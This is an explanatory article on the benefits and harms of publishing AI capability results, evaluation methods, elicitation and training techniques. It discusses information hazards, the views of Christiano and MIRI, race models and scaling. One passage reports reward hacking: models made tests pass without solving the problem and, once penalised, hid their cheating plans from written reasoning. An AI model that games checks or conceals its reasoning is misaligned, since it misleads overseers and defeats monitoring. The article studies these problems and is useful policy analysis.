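# Publishing information about AI capabilities: results, evaluation methods, elicitation and training techniques

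## Kinds of capability information and the harms of publishing them

Capability information is anything from which a reader can learn what an AI model can do, how someone measured that, or how the developer achieved it. It includes test scores, the test questions, the software that helped the model answer them, and the training that gave the model its ability. Companies that build large AI models test them and publish some of the results, as do government institutes and independent testing groups. The results usually appear in a model report (also called a model card or system card), a document that accompanies a new model and gives its test scores and a judgement of its risks.

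There are good reasons to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, argues that governments and outside experts need evidence from these tests to avoid too much caution as well as too little (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). But the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, test and deploy most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

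Some capability information also helps people do harm. This is most worrying with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe damage, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. How much a publication increases the risk of harm depends greatly on which information it reveals.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, including its tasks, conditions, grading and results. Suppose a company wants to test whether its new language model can tell bakers why a sourdough loaf failed. The subject is harmless and the numbers below are invented, but the test has the same parts as one of whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment.

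The company starts with pretraining, the broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. If it is given a description of a flat, gummy loaf, it may continue the text like a forum post, with more complaints about the loaf. At this stage, the company could already publish the design of the network, the sources of the text, the amount of computing power, or the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text held back from its training.

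Post-training comes next and shapes how a model uses what it has learned. The company first teaches the model to answer questions. Then it fine-tunes the model by training it further on a narrower set of data, in this case 4,000 bakers' logs with an expert's diagnosis in each. It also uses some reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes diagnoses and a program rewards the ones that match the known fault. The company could publish the logs, or it could keep the logs private and publish the method (the order of the stages, the reward rule and the settings).

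Then the engineers build a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Theirs has a calculator for the ratio of water to flour, a file for notes, and a loop in which the model drafts five diagnoses and keeps the most common one. They also try different prompts. All of this is elicitation, meaning any method of getting a model to show the most it can do. The company could mention the scaffold in one sentence of a report, or it could put all the code online.

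The test has 200 cases. Each lists the flour, water, temperatures and timings and describes the loaf, and the model being tested has to identify the fault and suggest a remedy. Three professional bakers write the answer key. A second model grades the answers, and the bakers regrade 50 of them by hand to check its grading. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, recommends much the same sequence in its guide to automated evaluations: choose what to evaluate, design the protocol, experiment with elicitation, write the code, then run and debug it.

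The base model gets 22 of the 200 cases right, or 11%. The post-trained model gets 48% on its own and 71% with the scaffold. Professional bakers average 68% and hobbyists 35%. Before the run, the company had decided that a score under 60% would rule out professional-level skill and that a higher one would call for more testing. McCaslin and colleagues use the same kind of 60% cut-off in their worked example. With the scaffold, the model scores above the cut-off, so it may diagnose failed loaves as well as a professional does. Nobody has yet measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have. A beginner might do just as well with a good baking book as with the model.

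These kinds of information are hard to separate. If a report gives a score of 48% without a scaffold and 71% with it, any competitor can see that the scaffold adds 23 points, even without reading its code. But careful readers want this kind of comparison. The standard by McCaslin and colleagues has 28 criteria, which include reporting results under alternative testing conditions, describing the elicitation, and providing at least one sample question with an answer.

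| Category | What it contains | A sparse disclosure | A full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Stages of training, reward rules, settings | The names of the general techniques | Code and settings with which others could repeat the training |
| Training data | Text and examples that the model learns from | Topics included and left out | The dataset, with the steps for collecting and filtering it |
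| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning for the test | A list of the tools the model had | Complete prompts and scaffold code |
| Test content | Questions, tasks, answer keys, grading rules | Subject and number of questions | Every question with its answer |
| Results | Scores, comparisons with people, transcripts | One overall score | Scores for each question and condition, with transcripts |
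| Overall verdict | The conclusion about ability or risk | Confirmation that a review took place | The conclusion with its thresholds, reasons and any dissent |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a similar scale for what developers could show outside evaluators, from minimal through substantial to comprehensive. At the comprehensive level, the categories overlap. According to the paper, full transcripts of internal tests might expose information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weak points in a model's safeguards, so a developer who releases "results" at that level also releases some test content and some elicitation methods. Fine-tuning also appears in two rows, because developers use it to build products and testers use it to find the limits of what a model can do.

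A sparse disclosure, such as a public statement that an independent review took place, gives outsiders some assurance. But as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, they can't learn from it what the reviewers found or whether the developer fixed any problems.

### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for this kind of danger comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information, such as an exaggerated claim about a model, also does damage, but it is a separate problem with a different remedy. Bostrom lists several dozen kinds of hazard, three of which matter for publishing about AI.

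A data hazard is a risk created by spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An AI example would be a fine-tuning dataset of expert laboratory troubleshooting.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can create risk even without such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to get others working on it. A paper reporting that a training method gave a model a surprising new skill could be an idea hazard even if it left out every setting.

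An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do damage must search among many possible methods, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. This type of hazard is particularly awkward for evaluators, because a list of dangerous-capability tests is in effect a list of what experts worry about most.

None of this is a case for secrecy, and Bostrom does not make one. His paper lists hazards without estimating how common or serious they are. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because a lack of information has its own dangers, which are often greater. Rules that restrict information have also tended to serve the people who hold it. Hiding information can backfire too. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he describes as rather dull, became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it, and an adversary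 who notices an attempt to hide a secret may conclude that it is worth having.

### Three routes to harm

Bostrom's types describe the form of the information, but not how it causes harm. Capability information can cause harm in three main ways.

The most obvious harm is misuse by someone who wants to do damage. The published material may contain dangerous knowledge itself, such as an answer to a question about weapons. It may help someone get more out of a model they already have, or only tell them that a model is worth trying. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, says that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may find it in its own interest to tell others, so that they can deal with it. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, however, could be sensitive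 to share.

The second route is acceleration, in which developers or investors learn something from a publication that speeds up AI progress. Most of this risk comes from publishing training and elicitation methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use, and less from model size, so a good technique is now very useful to a rival. Published transcripts can also help, because a developer can train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. People disagree about how much weight acceleration deserves. Those who fear it want more time to prepare safeguards, while AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that sharing what models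 can do reduces risk even if it also attracts investment.

The remaining way publication can cause harm is by making test results unreliable. If the company puts its 200 sourdough cases online with their answers, the next developer to collect text from the web will probably collect them too. That developer's model then learns to predict the answers, and nobody can tell whether a score of 90% reflects an understanding of dough or memorised answers. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination, and it can happen without bad intent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards agency NIST has set up a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

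An item can be harmless through one of these routes and do serious harm through another. The sourdough cases are useless to a terrorist and nearly useless to a rival laboratory, but publishing them ruins the test. A new reinforcement-learning method that makes models more persistent across all kinds of tasks contains no dangerous facts and spoils no test, but it might speed up the whole industry. Publishing a question about enhancing a virus, along with the correct answer, increases the risk of misuse and undermines measurement, but would teach AI developers almost nothing about building models. So "safe to publish" is an incomplete description unless the people using it say which harm they checked for.

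The remedies differ too. Redacting a pathogen's name does nothing to reduce acceleration. Keeping test questions private protects the measurement but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is sound.

### Why the norms of software security may not carry over

Computer security researchers have long limited misuse by reporting a flaw to the program's maker first, waiting for a repair, and then publishing. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of mass-produced fake text, and called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the policy also drew on that field. Grover's developers, who built their model to generate fake news so that others could study it, argued that bad actors would easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Two master's students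 at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them remarked that disclosure delays in software are often only about a month.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the analogy holds. Publication helps both attackers and defenders, so whether it reduces harm depends on which side gains more. Defenders often gain more from the disclosure of software flaws, because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so disclosure gives them little.

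The conclusion changes if those conditions change. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only real fix was to replace the locks in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Similarly, some viruses have no vaccine, however much defenders know about them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks. Their example is a gang that cloned a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The gang exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and cannot be patched. Detection software is a limited defence because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and a detector for cloned voices might require surveillance of ordinary calls and would raise false alarms. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose own researchers have probably already had the relevant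 insight. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be a net loss for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

The argument is conceptual, with no measurements of what attackers or defenders gained from any publication, and its cases are fake text and fake voices. It fits some capabilities better than others. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the code's owner can patch them, so the case for the old norm is much stronger. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse. It omits acceleration, contamination, and the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so a publication that fails on security grounds may still be worth making.

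### Four questions for any disclosure

Much of the framework applies outside its original setting, and four questions, three of them close to its concerns, will sort most cases. The first is how specific the information is. A worked diagnosis of a loaf helps a reader bake, while the statement "The model may diagnose loaves as well as a professional" does not. The security risks that McCaslin and colleagues give as examples all involve detail: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and facts about particular pathogens that few people know. But keeping information vague is only partly protective, because idea and attention hazards can arise without detail.

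The harm from publishing also depends on how easily others would find the information anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Publication adds less harm when an attacker might discover the same thing independently or hear it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count the possibility that another research group will soon publish it, and argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a sensible rule for the field, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by saying that another soon will. The rule is harder to accept for a laboratory that knows a rival's paper will appear next week, because withholding its own paper would then prevent very little harm.

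Publication matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on the kind of information. A scientific insight helps skilled groups who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) help those who could not have paid for the training. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few can use a pretraining recipe, whereas anyone with access to a suitable model can run a published scaffold. Differences like these are the reason for tiered disclosure, which gives different amounts of detail to the public, trusted experts and those responsible for the risk.

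A publisher usually can't take information back, because readers keep copies, and a conspicuous withdrawal may itself attract attention. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can cut off access later, but not once it has released the weights for download. This is some reason to wait when in doubt, though waiting may mean that governments have to decide on safeguards without the evidence. Some damage can be repaired at a cost. The baking company can keep its 200 cases private this year and release them next year, but if it publishes them now and regrets it, it will have to pay three bakers to write 200 more.

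## The case for and against publishing what models can do

Governments can learn from a published test result that AI models are becoming dangerous, but the same result can lead investors to fund a stronger model. In 2023, researchers who feared that people might lose control of advanced AI disagreed about which effect was larger. Many of them believed that measuring the general abilities of language models might do more harm than good.

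Paul Christiano took the other side in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), arguing that ARC Evals should eventually release considerably more about its tests. ARC Evals was the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit Christiano ran, and later became the independent organisation METR. That summer the team described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents it had built and most of what it had noticed about their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano had helped to start the project, and he concedes that it may look suspicious when all his arguments point the same way, but he says he supported the project because he already believed them.

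### What Christiano would share, and why

Christiano is mainly concerned with language model agents, which are language models inside a scaffold that lets them take many steps towards a goal, such as searching the web, writing a program and running it. He would publish the tasks and frameworks for testing agents, the results of particular agents, and discussions of what they do well and badly. He would also publish some information about an agent's design when it is hard to separate from the results, even if the design slightly improves on the best existing ones.

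Information about design is the most contentious. Nobody can interpret the sourdough model's score of 71%, for instance, without knowing something about its scaffold. One reader concluded from the post that methods for training base models should stay private, while tests and results are fine to share. The reader also approved of sharing prompts, scaffolds and post-training methods that get more out of a model without making its reasoning more opaque.

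Christiano expects publishing to help because people would no longer underestimate AI. A developer that underestimates what a thief could do with its model will spend too little on protecting the model from theft. Governments also respond to dangerous capabilities, and he thinks information about capabilities will affect policy more than investment unless a major accident happens first. Even a cautious developer that wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use may trust a test the model has recognised. Christiano thought this mattered most over the next few years, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

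He accepts that publication also speeds up progress. People who had underestimated models may invest more when they see what models can do, and researchers who see where models fail may find improvements faster. But he thinks these effects are small. The companies that want to scale up as fast as possible are already short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm adds little. People who work with language models every day already know well what they can do, so a published report mostly informs outsiders. Researchers also tend to discover useful techniques without reading about them. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and staff at OpenAI had discussed the idea before training the model.

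Overall, Christiano makes a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the costs of acceleration. But if he has overestimated the benefits threefold and underestimated the costs threefold, the ratio falls by a factor of nine. A ratio of five becomes about 0.6, which means sharing does net harm, and a ratio of ten becomes about 1.1, which means it barely breaks even.

The reason that has held up worst is probably that insiders have little to learn. Christiano thought that recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which developers could build without knowing in detail what the models got wrong. Now that more of the gains come from post-training, a list of tasks on which agents fail can help a developer choose what to train next. The leading companies can write such lists themselves, though, so a published list would mainly help developers that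 trail them.

### Overhang, and the price of a day

Christiano argues separately that accelerating work on agents may not be so bad. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on scaffolds, and scaffolds mattered a lot, a modest later investment could produce a sudden jump in ability. He calls this an "overhang". In the sourdough example, if nobody had built the scaffold, the model would have seemed stuck at 48% until somebody spent a few weeks building it and gained 23 points. Christiano would rather see that jump early, when the underlying models are weak, than late, when they are strong and investors are keen. Doing the easy work now also leaves less for later, which slows later progress.

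He puts rough numbers on the trade. Suppose that publishing something about agents accelerates AI by one day now. Let *r* be the number of days that come back later because the easy improvements are already gone, and let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect, measured in present days, is

*rv* − 1.

Christiano guesses that *r* is 0.5, but he is sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9. For technical safety research, he guesses that *v* is about 2, because researchers will be able to study failures in systems much more like the ones that worry them. At these values the net effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent.

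| Days returned later (*r*) | A later day is worth 1 day now | Worth 2 days now | Worth 4 days now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The trade is worthwhile only if *v* is greater than 1/*r*. If a quarter of a day is recovered later for each day lost now, a later day must be worth more than four present ones, and if nothing is recovered, the trade is never worthwhile. Christiano thinks *v* may be well above 2 for policy. He considered one extra day for policy work in 2023 far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. Two doublings would make *v* equal to 4, and at *r* = 0.5 each day of acceleration would then produce a net gain worth one present day.

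All these numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured *r* or *v*, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since that would mean comparing our history with one in which people had published less. Christiano instead imagines that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger number of worse computers. He thinks the world would have been safer, because further scaling would soon have become too expensive.

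The calculation also applies narrowly. Averaged over every kind of AI progress, *r* is zero, because accelerating everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly a day closer. The result for agents is favorable only because Christiano thinks people were neglecting them. He estimates that *r* is well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. At *r* = −0.5 and *v* = 2, each day of acceleration would lose two days. Even for agents, he strongly discourages anyone from speeding up progress as a way of improving safety.

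Commenters on the post questioned both parts of the trade. One pointed out that engineers who practise building agents now will be better at it when stronger models arrive, which would lower *r*. Christiano had anticipated a version of this objection, that early acceleration would persist through momentum, and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. Another commenter noted that the argument depends on the next jump in ability not being catastrophic. This seems right to me, because days gained later can make up for a day lost now only if people are still able to use them.

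### Whether agents would stay legible

Christiano also thought that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents of 2023 split a task into steps that a person could read and judge. The program AutoGPT, for example, had a language model write its own list of subtasks and work through them. At each step the model did roughly what it predicted a person would approve of, so it had no numerical target to game. Christiano thought such agents might become as useful as people before there was any serious reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend.

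The most substantial objection came from a commenter who expected developers to stop building agents like this and instead train them end to end, using reinforcement learning on complicated tasks and rewarding whatever succeeded. The agents would then do more of their planning internally, where people couldn't read it, which would make them among the worst kinds of AI to audit. The commenter also noted that AutoGPT did not work. Christiano replied that models were already improving by imitating human reasoning steps and combining them, and that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference.

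Later events support the objection more than the reply. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming, and developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents on longer tasks with tools. Reward hacking has accompanied this training. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, and in 2026 METR reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents were still much less useful than humans when the problem became serious, so Christiano's expectation looks wrong.

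He did better on a related prediction, offering to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning or tool use would keep widening. The reasoning models of the next few years relied on that gap. Their written reasoning has also helped people catch cheating. In OpenAI's experiment, the model often wrote down its plan to fool the tests. But when the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without writing them down, so whether written reasoning reveals cheating depends on how developers train the model.

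Another objection was that the value of a test depends on what other people would have tried anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity. If people are about to build such a system, testing it carefully in a controlled setting first is clearly useful, but building a better version that nobody else would have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's point about counterfactual possession, and both are hard to apply because evaluators rarely know what others will try.

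Christiano replied to doubts about agents by arguing that publication could be justified either by the general value of information about capabilities or by the benefits of some improvements to agents, and that either reason was enough. Another commenter agreed that understanding capabilities was valuable, but was unsure about agents and wanted great care with anything that might leak technical secrets.

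That reply supports only part of the original proposal. The value of understanding is a good reason to publish results, and to publish tasks when doing so doesn't spoil the test. It is a weaker reason to publish the design of a better agent, since a government official can learn that an agent completed a task without learning how to build one. The case for publishing design details relied heavily on Christiano's claims about safe agents and overhang, and the claim about safe agents is now hard to defend.

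### The case for staying quiet

Some organisations adopted the opposite default before Christiano wrote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would keep most of its results internal. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

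MIRI's main worry was that it couldn't predict where an idea would lead, which it illustrated with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so a safety insight of this kind should spread as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A safety insight like that might help developers build more powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later. Since researchers can't tell at first which kind of insight they have found, MIRI favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

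It also observed that secrecy changed how its researchers thought. Many shied away from ideas that might help AI developers, and they reported thinking more freely in private discussions, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without agreement. This evidence is self-reported and comes from a small group that was already worried about the problem, but it describes a real drawback of openness that would not appear in a count of leaked secrets.

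MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems. It also acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because a new theory would have little time to affect them. But it did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of capability information than to others. MIRI was protecting early theoretical work, which it thought few outsiders could use yet, so they lost little by waiting. Test results lose value much faster, because a report on a dangerous ability is most useful while people are still deciding whether to release the model. Test results are also unlikely to open a new field of research the way probability theory did. MIRI's argument for delay is much stronger for new training methods, which might do so.

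The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI company in London, sorted projects into secret, private and public. Named individuals could know about a secret project, listed groups about a private one, and anyone about a public one. Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it and what they could say to others. Staff could ask for any new project to start as secret, and the company would normally agree. Making a private project public required consent from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Christiano was among the people Conjecture considered for that role.

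Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each employee is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, but even if they don't, a secret that everyone in a company knows is unlikely to stay secret for long.

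The policy gave five examples of information that staff should presume dangerous, all about training networks faster. Three were obvious, such as the code for a faster method. The other two were the fact that Conjecture had used a published technique to speed up training, and even the fact that it was interested in doing so, because revealing either would draw attention to the technique. These are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, and they are easy to create by accident. For example, if a model report names the public technique behind a big improvement, rivals learn which of the many published papers to read.

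None of the five examples was a test score, so Conjecture and Christiano disagreed less than their default positions suggest. The two positions conflict most clearly when readers need an agent's design to understand a result, but publishing the design could speed up other developers.

Secrecy can also weaken the safety researchers it is meant to help. A commenter on Christiano's post worried that safety researchers would withhold ideas from one another while capability researchers kept discussing theirs openly. Some people in safety circles had expected agents like AutoGPT, but these agents seemed to surprise many others.

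Developers have options between full publication and silence. The post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that they share sensitive tests privately with other laboratories, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, semi-random sample with transcripts. The sample would let outsiders check a test's quality while most of its questions stayed out of future training data. METR had this kind of private access when it reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment. Private sharing does less for the public understanding that Christiano wanted, because most readers must trust the people who saw the evidence.

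### A survey of likely objectors

When many groups can each publish something, the most optimistic of them may do so even if nearly everyone else thinks it harmful. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Christiano thought that a small group should not take a risky action when most informed people opposed it. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities, but he had no count of how many did.

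Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted to offer grants for better measurements of what language model agents could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring powerful AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. Before going ahead, she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI whether the grants would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

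The result of 25 out of 30 is weaker than it sounds. Only 16 respondents had an immediately positive reaction, and 11 felt torn. Cotra chose the sample herself, although she tried to include the main schools of thought. She began her email by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. She could see who sent each reply, and her employer funded much of the field. She was also married to Christiano, which she disclosed when she explained why ARC Evals could not apply for a grant. A commenter argued that an independent party should have run the survey.

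Low turnout can't explain the majority, because even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. But the pressure to please a funder is harder to rule out. The question was also about paying for measurements, so the survey is only indirect evidence about whether evaluators should publish a given transcript or scaffold.

The doubters' reasons are at least as useful as the count. Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered that he had no idea, feared that tests would give a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for responding once they showed that models had dangerous capabilities. This challenges the largest benefit Christiano claimed, because understanding reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money funded. He thought spending $5 million to train language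 models across many game environments would be bad, and fine-tuning runs costing less than $1 million were probably good.

Cotra's team went ahead. In its 2025 call for further proposals, Open Philanthropy reported that government institutes in the UK and the US had already used several of the resulting tests on new models before release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By then many developers had made "if-then commitments", promising to take a step such as tightening security if a model reached a certain level of ability. These commitments work only with good measurements, so they are a partial answer to Soares. But Open Philanthropy also warned that some existing tests were already too easy, and that few could provide strong evidence that a model was dangerous, rather than evidence that it wasn't. The money produced tests that governments used, but that doesn't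 show that anyone made a safer decision as a result.

### Secrecy close to human-level AI

Daniel Kokotajlo once thought openness about the most advanced AI was bad for humanity, because it would intensify competition and reward whoever cut corners on safety. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

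Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to automate its own research. He guessed that companies already typically waited three to nine months to announce a new capability. In his scenario, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They might get it wrong and lose control of the system, and if they got it right, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

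He worries less about competition than he used to because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, and points out that the American project to build an atomic bomb stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. So he wants companies to publish their best internal test scores once they pass certain thresholds, along with their arguments for why their systems are safe. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to their internal models. He would not release the models' weights, and he accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner.

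A commenter pointed out a weakness in the atomic bomb comparison. American AI companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States, so they could learn a great deal from openness. Internal scores and accounts of how a company uses its models would point rivals towards promising research and help them raise money. Access to the models would let rivals distil them. The commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much openness would speed rivals up, which neither side had estimated.

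Another commenter answered that the right comparison was between every company having to disclose and none disclosing. The commenter argued that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, but the public and most officials don't, and without a credible source they can dismiss warnings as hype. The original critic was sympathetic to this but replied that companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that take safety most seriously, so equal disclosure could help reckless companies at their expense.

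This debate conflates two effects of publication. A rival may learn how to build something, or may learn only how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager isolate the second effect in a mathematical model of a technology race, where each team can put more effort into capability at the expense of safety and the winner gains a large advantage. Public knowledge of where the teams stand can reduce risk-taking, because a team that wrongly believed it was behind loses that reason to take risks. It can also increase risk-taking, because two teams that discover they are nearly level may each cut corners for a small edge.

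Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the more capable team wins. In a standard formula from the economics of contests, a team with capability *x* beats a team with capability *y* with probability *x*ᵈ / (*x*ᵈ + *y*ᵈ), where *d* is the decisiveness. A team with twice its rival's capability wins half the time when *d* is 0, 67% of the time when *d* is 1, and 97% when *d* is 5.

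Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is low, the race is safe whatever the teams know, because cutting corners gains a team too little to justify the risk of an accident. The danger rises with decisiveness in almost every case. At first it is greatest when each team's capability is private, and public knowledge becomes the most dangerous state only when the race is highly decisive. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed the extreme case, in which the more capable team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness helps at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and they warn readers not to rely heavily on any single model, including theirs.

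Their result is awkward for Kokotajlo, who wants the most disclosure when AGI is close. If AGI can automate AI research, a small lead at that point might settle the race, and the model favours secrecy in that situation. He can reply that teams already racing flat out have no more corners to cut, and that governments will learn who is ahead through spies anyway. His argument depends heavily on whether either claim is true of American companies competing with one another, and he offers little evidence about this.

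To avoid some of this problem, an evaluator could publish only the best result on each task across all the models it tested, without naming the model, as a comment on Christiano's post suggested. Governments would still learn what AI could do, but rivals would find it harder to tell who was ahead. A member of ARC Evals replied that the team had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Without the names, though, outsiders can't hold a company to an if-then commitment, because the commitment applies to that company's particular model and they don't know which score belongs to it.

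## Methods for training general-purpose models

Christiano argued for openness about test results and the design of agents, but not about better ways of training the underlying models. Safety-minded developers keep these methods private more often than any other information.

A training method is the set of choices a developer makes in turning data and computing power into a model. The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has and whether each word passes through all of it or only a part. The data mixture is how much of the training text is web pages, code, mathematics and so on, and the order in which the model trains on them. Optimisation covers how the network's parameters change after each batch of text and how engineers respond when a training run becomes unstable. For reinforcement learning, the developer also chooses the tasks, the reward, and how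 many attempts the model makes at each task.

The developer must also decide how to spend its computing budget. The number of calculations in pretraining is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. On a fixed budget, a larger network has to learn from less text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared two models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion. The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ calculations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so they cost about the same to train, but Chinchilla did better on the great majority of tests. The researchers concluded that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the text.

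The Chinchilla paper recommends increasing model size and training data in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. This advice is simple, and any company with enough chips could follow it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

### Safety reasons and business reasons

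A better training method usually improves many abilities at once. If a company publishes a way to make reinforcement learning work with half as many examples, others can use it to train models for chemistry or hacking. Developers can also easily adopt each other's methods, because nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer architecture, which Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI used to build its GPT models. A developer can replace a leaked test question or block a user from its servers, but it can't take back a training method once rivals have learned it.

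Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It defined this research as work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, and gave more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms as examples.

Wasil and colleagues explain why a cautious developer might want to slow its rivals down. If 20 laboratories are within three months of the leader, each will feel pressure to cut back on safety, and the pressure grows as others do so. A leader with a larger margin can spend time on safety research. Open publication also helps careless developers, who may be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system even if they are only a tenth of the field. This argument assumes that the leaders are fairly responsible. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating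 power in a few firms could be undesirable if the leaders aren't responsible.

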